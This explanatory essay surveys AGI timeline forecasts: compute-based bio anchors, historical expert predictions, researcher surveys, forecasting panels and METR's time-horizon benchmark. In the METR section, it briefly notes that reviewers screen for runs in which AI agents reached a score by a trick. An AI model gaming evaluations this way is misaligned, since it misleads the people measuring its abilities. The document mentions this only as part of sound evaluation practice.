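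The comparison must be wrong somewhere, most likely because a baby doesn't start from nothing. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on its brain, and the 10^9 seconds don't include that time. Present training methods may also get less out of each operation than a child does. Or the brain may perform more operations per second than Carlsmith's range allows, but this would not change the date much. At 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thinks is probably more than enough, a 32-year upbringing comes to 10^30 operations, or 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute grew tenfold a year, it would reach that amount in 3.3 years.

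### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used estimates like these in 2020 to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this as AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI explains, her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, which lets forecasters work with a measurable quantity. Nobody knew how much training such AI would need, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found each. She reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

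The low estimate assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime. The middle estimates assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and is trained on as much data as experience with smaller networks suggests it needs. The computation needed for each training example depends on how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a one-second example takes 10^15 FLOP and a year-long example takes about 3 × 10^22. A model that can learn only from year-long examples would therefore need about 30 million times as much computation as one trained on the same number of one-second examples.

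The high anchor assumes that engineers can do no better than repeat evolution. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* describes it as the computation done by all animals, from the first ones with neurons to modern humans. Nematode worms did so much of this computation that Cotra could ignore every other animal. The usual figure is about 10^41 FLOP, but Alexander (2026) gives 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast.

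The low and high anchors are far apart, but the gap is more manageable when converted into years. Each power of ten takes one year at tenfold annual growth and 1.43 years at fivefold annual growth.

| Lifetime anchor (FLOP) | Years to reach 10^41 at 5× a year | Years to reach 10^41 at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 27 | 19 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 17 |
| 10^26 | 21 | 15 |

If 10^45 is the right total, we have to add about six years in the middle column and four in the last. Growing from Grok 4's level in 2025, training compute would reach 10^41 around 2039 at the faster rate and around 2045 at the slower one. Two guesses that differ by a factor of 10^17 give dates within a working lifetime of each other, as long as the growth lasts.

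Cotra's growth rates were slower than either of these. Scott Alexander reported in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, that she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had decided that transformative AI would soon follow AI able to automate most AI research. In early 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts from that January about AI and software engineering already looked much too conservative.

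### Why 2052 was probably too late

Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's forecast for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. She expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but Epoch AI's data for the following years showed a factor of 10.7. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured gain was about 200%.

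Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. That study alone would have implied an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on a broad ability would lag behind progress on a narrow test, and she said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old test, while many remained to be found at the frontier.

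An error in the assumed growth rate shifts the date more when more growth is needed. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, but only 12 at 10.7 times a year. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

Alexander is pleased that this fits what people now expect, but the arrival of AGI would be a better test. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander finds that the date hardly changes if we keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting hours to days. That shows her choice of weights mattered little, but the date could still be wrong if the brain is the wrong thing to measure.

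### What makes compute grow, and what could stop it

Genewein and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind report, break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, a trend six decades old. Investment in hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year for a decade. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, though one recent estimate is 6. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years of that would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They warn that any of the factors could be off, and that the errors would compound.

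Growth in investment is the factor that most obviously cannot last. If an industry spent $500 billion on computers this year and multiplied that by 2.5 each year, in five years it would be spending about $49 trillion a year, around two-fifths of what the world now produces annually. Investors would have to see extraordinary profits along the way to keep paying.

Electricity might run short before money does, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. If chips become more energy-efficient about as fast as they become cheaper, the first two factors together multiply power use by 2.5 each year, or roughly a hundredfold in five years. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, would then need a hundred gigawatts, about a fifth of the average electricity use of the United States.

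Cheaper hardware depends on a small number of chip factories that each cost billions of dollars. A war could close some of them, and governments could limit what they make. Transistors also can't keep shrinking forever. Physics allows computing far more efficient than the brain's, which Yudkowsky estimates is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit, but engineers have to find new ways to improve efficiency every year.

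Progress in algorithms depends on ideas, experiments and data. Researchers test many of their ideas with large training runs, so if computing power stopped growing, progress in algorithms would probably slow too. High-quality human text may run out, but Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around this fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations or in the real world.

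The three factors are unlikely to stop growing at the same time. If only investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a given AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But if only the hardware trend continued, at 1.5 times a year, closing the gap of 14.3 powers of ten between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor would take 81 years. That would move the anchor's date from 2039 to 2106, even if nothing new were learned about the brain.

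They see no certain obstacle before the end of this decade, when effective compute could be a thousand times what it is now. They also think it equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then. More compute also does not translate directly into more ability. If each step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold annual growth produces one step a year.

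### The wrong thing to measure?

Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, thinks the anchors have no bearing on the date. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers first used 20 watts. Counting operations is no better, in his view, because a different design would use them differently. The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two factors.

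He is also confident that a good design could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, because the brain has to make up for its slow neurons by running so many of them at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations have to wait for an earlier result. A spreadsheet program might need a billion processors on a machine that ran at 100 cycles a second, but that number wouldn't be a measure of how much arithmetic a spreadsheet needs.

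Cotra had anticipated much of this. In passages Karnofsky quotes from her report, she argued that by the time one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the anchors set an upper bound on how long we are likely to wait. Karnofsky made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A cheaper design of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind would bring the date forward, which is consistent with an upper bound.

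It is only a soft bound, and Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate because other considerations pointed the other way. She thought the model would overstate the chances for the next few years, because data, testing and regulation could all lag behind the computers, and understate them for the 2070s, because people would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

Yudkowsky answered that even a soft bound assumes the compute-heavy route would eventually work. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 if scaled up to the size of a brain, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. So far this has turned out too pessimistic. Alexander finds that the relation between compute and performance has mostly held, with one change around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation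 to work through a problem before answering. That makes the bound more believable than it was in 2021, though it could still fail at some larger scale.

An upper bound does not rule out an early date. Karnofsky concedes that the anchors give no reason to change one's mind to someone who expects AI soon on other grounds. People who build models from compute trends have also moved closer to expecting AI soon. In their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the central estimates of such models in the 2030s, well before the median in the latest large survey of AI researchers. They want independent analysts to challenge the forecasting models' assumptions as hard as others challenge those of climate models. Language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction.

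With forecasts this short, the definition of the target starts to matter as much as the calculation. In 2020, defining it as a machine that transforms the economy rather than one that automates AI research might have moved a forecast from 30 years to 35. Cotra now warns in Planned Obsolescence that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

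## What experts have predicted and how the predictions fared

Researchers were predicting dates for human-level machines long before they had any trend in training compute to extend, and the earliest forecasts can now be checked. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would do well at his imitation game, which is a typed conversation. He expected that after five minutes an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from a person. No program could do this in 2000. Language models probably can now, about 25 years later than he predicted. He had assumed the machine would have a memory of 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), which is roughly what an ordinary home computer had in 2000. Like Moravec, he was right about when the hardware would arrive but expected the software too early.

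Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In a 1970 article on Shakey, Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later disputed the quotation. Colleagues who told Darrach that this was too hopeful often predicted fifteen years instead, but no such machine existed by 1985 either.

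In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. A robot that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible plans, and a faster computer helps little in searching that many. He was largely right about the methods of the time. Public funding for AI in Britain shrank sharply after his report.

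Famous failures may be a biased sample, since people rarely quote cautious forecasts. Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, describe a more systematic check by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were indistinguishable both from non-experts' predictions and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to say that AI was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year it was. The dataset is small and untidy because most old predictions were informal remarks about vague targets. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people who build AI are good at predicting when it will arrive.

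### The sceptics' record

IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collects technologists' views on when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil stood by his prediction of 2029. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about novel situations as fluently as people. The economist Robin Hanson estimated about a century if engineers managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they didn't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said well over 100 years, but he had changed the question to require that the machine also be as conscious as a person.

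Marcus's predicted range doesn't begin until 2037, and probably nobody alive today will live long enough to check Hanson's or Brooks's predictions. Brooks was no more optimistic five years later, when Hurt (2022), in *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind*, quoted his view that AI was probably "a few hundred years" less advanced than most people thought. Shane Saunderson, a robotics engineer, told Hurt he doubted that we would understand our own intelligence within ten years, let alone copy it. The physicist Max Tegmark gave the usual reply, that building an aeroplane turned out to be easier than working out how birds fly.

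Sceptics' short-range forecasts are easier to score, and lately they have done badly. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

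Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's forecasts for a test of hard programming problems, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives those for the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs.

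| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of FrontierMath problems solved (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) (median expert) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Time horizon at 80% success (median expert, asked in spring 2026) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's chart by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
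| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, written with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the second proof had passed an independent series of technical checks within a week, although the Clay Institute had not recognised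 it. If either result stands, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late.

Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast results between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score rather than add to it, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

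In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent soon after. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts on record, though many readers dismissed it as science fiction, and it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario describes what Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later.

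If events move at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, something it puts in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between about March 2028 and January 2029. Those dates may be too early, because the scenario's events speed up once AI systems do the research, and accuracy on the slow part is weak evidence of accuracy on the fast part.

There are other reasons not to read too much into the scoring. Forecasters mostly answered questions about test scores and revenue because those are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on tests. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Some leaders of AI companies made predictions that were considerably wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected a system more intelligent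 than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that "by 2026 or 2027" AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, and the end of that period is still a little over a year away.

Accuracy in predicting next year's scores may also be a weak guide to who is right about the date of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the accuracy of respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with that of respondents who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People who agree on how fast the scores will rise can still disagree about what a machine with those scores could do.

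### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading conferences in the previous year. The October 2023 round covered six conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio. It did not publish the results until September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

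The main question is when high-level machine intelligence, which covers every human task, will be feasible, whether or not anyone would actually use it to replace workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. If one researcher puts the chance by 2047 at 90%, another at 50% and a third at 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, even though that is the 50% year for only one of the three.

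| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, which is probably a matter of rounding.)

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed in the six years before 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a survey one year later. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. In 2016, the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance was 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. The passage of time accounts for only eight of the 27 years' difference, so researchers have changed their minds. But 18 years is still within the range of 15 to 25 years that forecasters have always favored. If a 2030 survey also puts the date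 18 years away, there will again be reason to suspect that forecasters keep predicting the same distance whatever the year.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. On average, the date by which researchers expected AI to do them moved only one year earlier, and for eleven tasks it moved later. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the expected date had moved later since then. The big shift was in answers to the most distant and least specific question, where researchers have the least evidence.

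### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

In 2023 respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. Grace and colleagues count labour as fully automated when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates ought to be close together, since it is hard to see what job could be left if machines can do every task, but they have been more than 50 years apart in all four surveys.

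*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that some participants answered one question and some the other, so no individual researcher necessarily gave contradictory answers. In that round, the first forecast was based on 1,714 answers and the second on 774. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions, and the gap must come mainly from the questions.

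Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference. They point out that only the first question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and that the second came at the end of a series. Respondents had first given dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a job that is hard to automate in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. People who were asked the first question may have pictured a typical task, or a very clever computer.

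We can't tell from this explanation which date to believe. A researcher with long timelines can say that "every task" includes the hard cases, so people who had just thought about a hard case gave the more careful answer. A researcher with short timelines can reply that people who consider jobs one by one forget that a machine able to do AI research would help automate the others. Anyone who quotes 2047 without 2116 is siding with the second researcher, perhaps without realizing it.

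The forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for probabilities or dates. Half of the respondents were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was within a given number of years, such as 20. The other half were asked when its probability would reach a given level, such as 50%. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, and the second group's put it 17 years away, in 2040. One possible reason is that people asked for the chance of something extraordinary by a given year tend to write down a modest number, while people asked when the chance will reach 50% assume that it will. The forecast of 2047 combines both groups. Even the first group's 34 years was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years, so the wording didn't produce the shift between the two surveys.

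Wording can change forecasts far more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier survey in which the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Very small probabilities are especially easy to distort, and the median date of AGI is probably less sensitive to wording, but even a much smaller effect could be large.

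### A panel, a platform and a few individuals

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026, using a much longer definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a human professional. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They also said when they would expect this agreement, if it happens.

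The median expert gave it an 80% chance. On the assumption that it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and 2047 as the date. Because of that assumption, the experts give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. By 2065 it is 75% of 80%, or 60%. The overall chance passes 50% somewhere between, probably in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

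The definition is stricter than most uses of "AGI", but in important ways it is less demanding than high-level machine intelligence. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. The panel still gave a later date than the 2042 of the latest AI Impacts survey, even though these looser requirements would suggest an earlier one. This may be partly because a company can have a machine well before selling it, and most experts may take years to agree that it meets the definition. The rest of the difference must come from who answered and how they were asked.

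Metaculus, a website where anybody can post forecasts and build up a score, has had an open question on AGI for years. The median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to around 2030 by 2025, but has since moved later. Sarma and colleagues give about 2033 for early 2026, and the site's own list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026. Kokotajlo also postponed his date by about three years in late 2025. People who revise in both directions are at least responding to evidence, and a delay of two or three years is small compared with the earlier shift of forty.

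Metaculus has a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but its AGI forecasts have known weaknesses. To make a question resolvable, the site must define "AGI" as a list of concrete achievements. Such a list is usually easier to satisfy than the idea behind it, so the site's dates are probably too early compared with the surveys. The dates also depend heavily on which achievements are included. In the July list, the date for "weakly general" AI was August 2028, four years before the date for the fuller version, even though many of the same people forecast both.

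Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped define the measure of universal intelligence, is one of the few people who have publicly kept to one forecast for years. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In November 2026, according to Inc. Russia, he raised the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of scientific results obtained with AI, many of which had yet to pass independent checks. Legg works for a company that hopes to build AGI and would profit from it. His idea of AGI is also closer to what an ordinary person can do than to the panel's standard of a 90th-percentile professional. Even allowing for his employer's interest and his lower standard, he is much more confident about 2028 than the panel is about 2039.

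### What remains when people agree on the definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some of this disagreement, but by no means all of it. They divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. In the first, a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it in ordinary products and workplaces. In the third, it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, for example, productivity across the sector lagged two to four decades behind the first adopters.

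Even technical terms vary in meaning between surveys. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts uses the term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two definitions are easily confused, and at one point Sarma and colleagues attach the older one to the AI Impacts result.

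Even if everyone agreed on a definition and had the same data, their forecasts could still differ. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations, reach very different dates. They disagree mostly about whether the present method, large neural networks with ever more compute and data, is enough. Those who think it is point out that performance has improved regularly with scale over several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason for this to stop at any particular point. They expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

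Their opponents accept the regularity but doubt that it leads to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a system trained to predict the next piece of text has no model of the physical world and cannot plan. He wants to train systems to make more abstract predictions about what happens in the world. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Other sceptics think AGI will require ideas that nobody has had yet, and expect it in the 2050s or later. Some add that present systems may be unable to invent those ideas.

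To help settle this, Sarma and colleagues would look at how the next much larger models, costing $10 billion or more to train, do on problems unlike those in their training data and on long tasks where an early mistake ruins the later steps. If these models still fail in odd places, the case for a missing ingredient gets stronger. Higher scores on existing tests won't settle the question, since both sides expect them.

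Even people who agree about that disagree about how quickly the economy would absorb a machine that could do the work. They also disagree about how much AI systems would speed up AI research, which can move a forecast from decades to years. Discussion alone doesn't seem to resolve such differences. In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments about the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially.

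We can't yet tell who is best at forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived and no one has a resolved forecast of it. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters have that training but lack the technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how much weight to give each group. Superforecasters have recently been less accurate than researchers on short-range questions about AI, but that record covers only 18 months.

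Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Money and talented people go where success seems near, and this may bring it nearer. Gordon Moore thought his rule about the growth of computer chips had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every manufacturer knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the rule. Lighthill's report may have held progress back, since AI in Britain was unlikely to do well after losing its funding. A company that raises billions of dollars on the promise of AGI benefits from predicting an early date, whether or not the prediction is right.

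### Who answers, and what the median leaves out

About one in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, down from 15% in 2023. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Her team had tried to measure the problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, though senior people were busier and less likely to respond. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Such comparisons can't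 show whether people with a certain opinion stayed away, although they can rule out a bias by seniority or country.

The sample is also biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented. Those staff have seen the newest systems and, by most accounts, expect AGI sooner than academics do, but they also have a financial interest in its arrival. Including more of them would probably make the median forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate. Forecasts of the same event also differ by where respondents studied. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

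Any median also leaves out most of what the respondents said. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's own answer and the other half to disagreement between experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, presumably meaning at least 81% and at most 30%.

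An average forecast can hide disagreement that matters to somebody who has to prepare. An average of 10% for AGI by 2030 could mean that every expert sees a small chance, or that one in ten is certain of it and the rest think it impossible. In the second case, it would be worth finding out what evidence convinced the one in ten. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, this will not show that they were wrong, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

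In October 2026, AI researchers disagreed widely about whether and when AGI would arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a nine-day survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought nobody could ever build it. More than half said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to compare with the larger surveys.

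## What tests of present systems show

Tests of AI systems can show which kinds of work machines already do well, but they can't settle whether AGI already exists, since that depends partly on the definition. The results are very uneven. An AI model contributed a great deal to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, yet a month before the proof came out, agents at OpenAI were still failing more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

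### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of each task is the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score by a trick.

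Success gets less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve comes from a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*. It gives the chance of success, p, at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve.

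If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b is 1, the formula simplifies to 16 / (16 + t), where t is in hours.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 32 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 99% |

The same agent therefore has a 50% horizon of two working days and an 80% horizon of half a day. Someone who needed it to be right 99 times in 100 could give it only ten-minute jobs. The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. In May 2026 the highest 50% horizon on METR's chart was at least 16 hours, and the highest 80% horizon was about three hours.

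An agent's 80% success rate on four-hour tasks is an average across tasks, some of which it may always complete and others it may always fail. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks in the last group.

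The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR recalculated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* give later figures for two Anthropic models. Metavert relies on a report by The Decoder.

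| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
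| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |

(METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its January figures are slightly out of date.)

The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The slowest rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the fastest by 17. But the rate depends on the tasks used. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. GPT-5's measured horizon was also 55% longer with the new tasks, although the model hadn't changed.

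Even the software that runs the test affects the score somewhat. When METR moved to a new testing system and repeated the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes are well within the confidence intervals, but they are larger than some of the gaps between rival models that people argue about.

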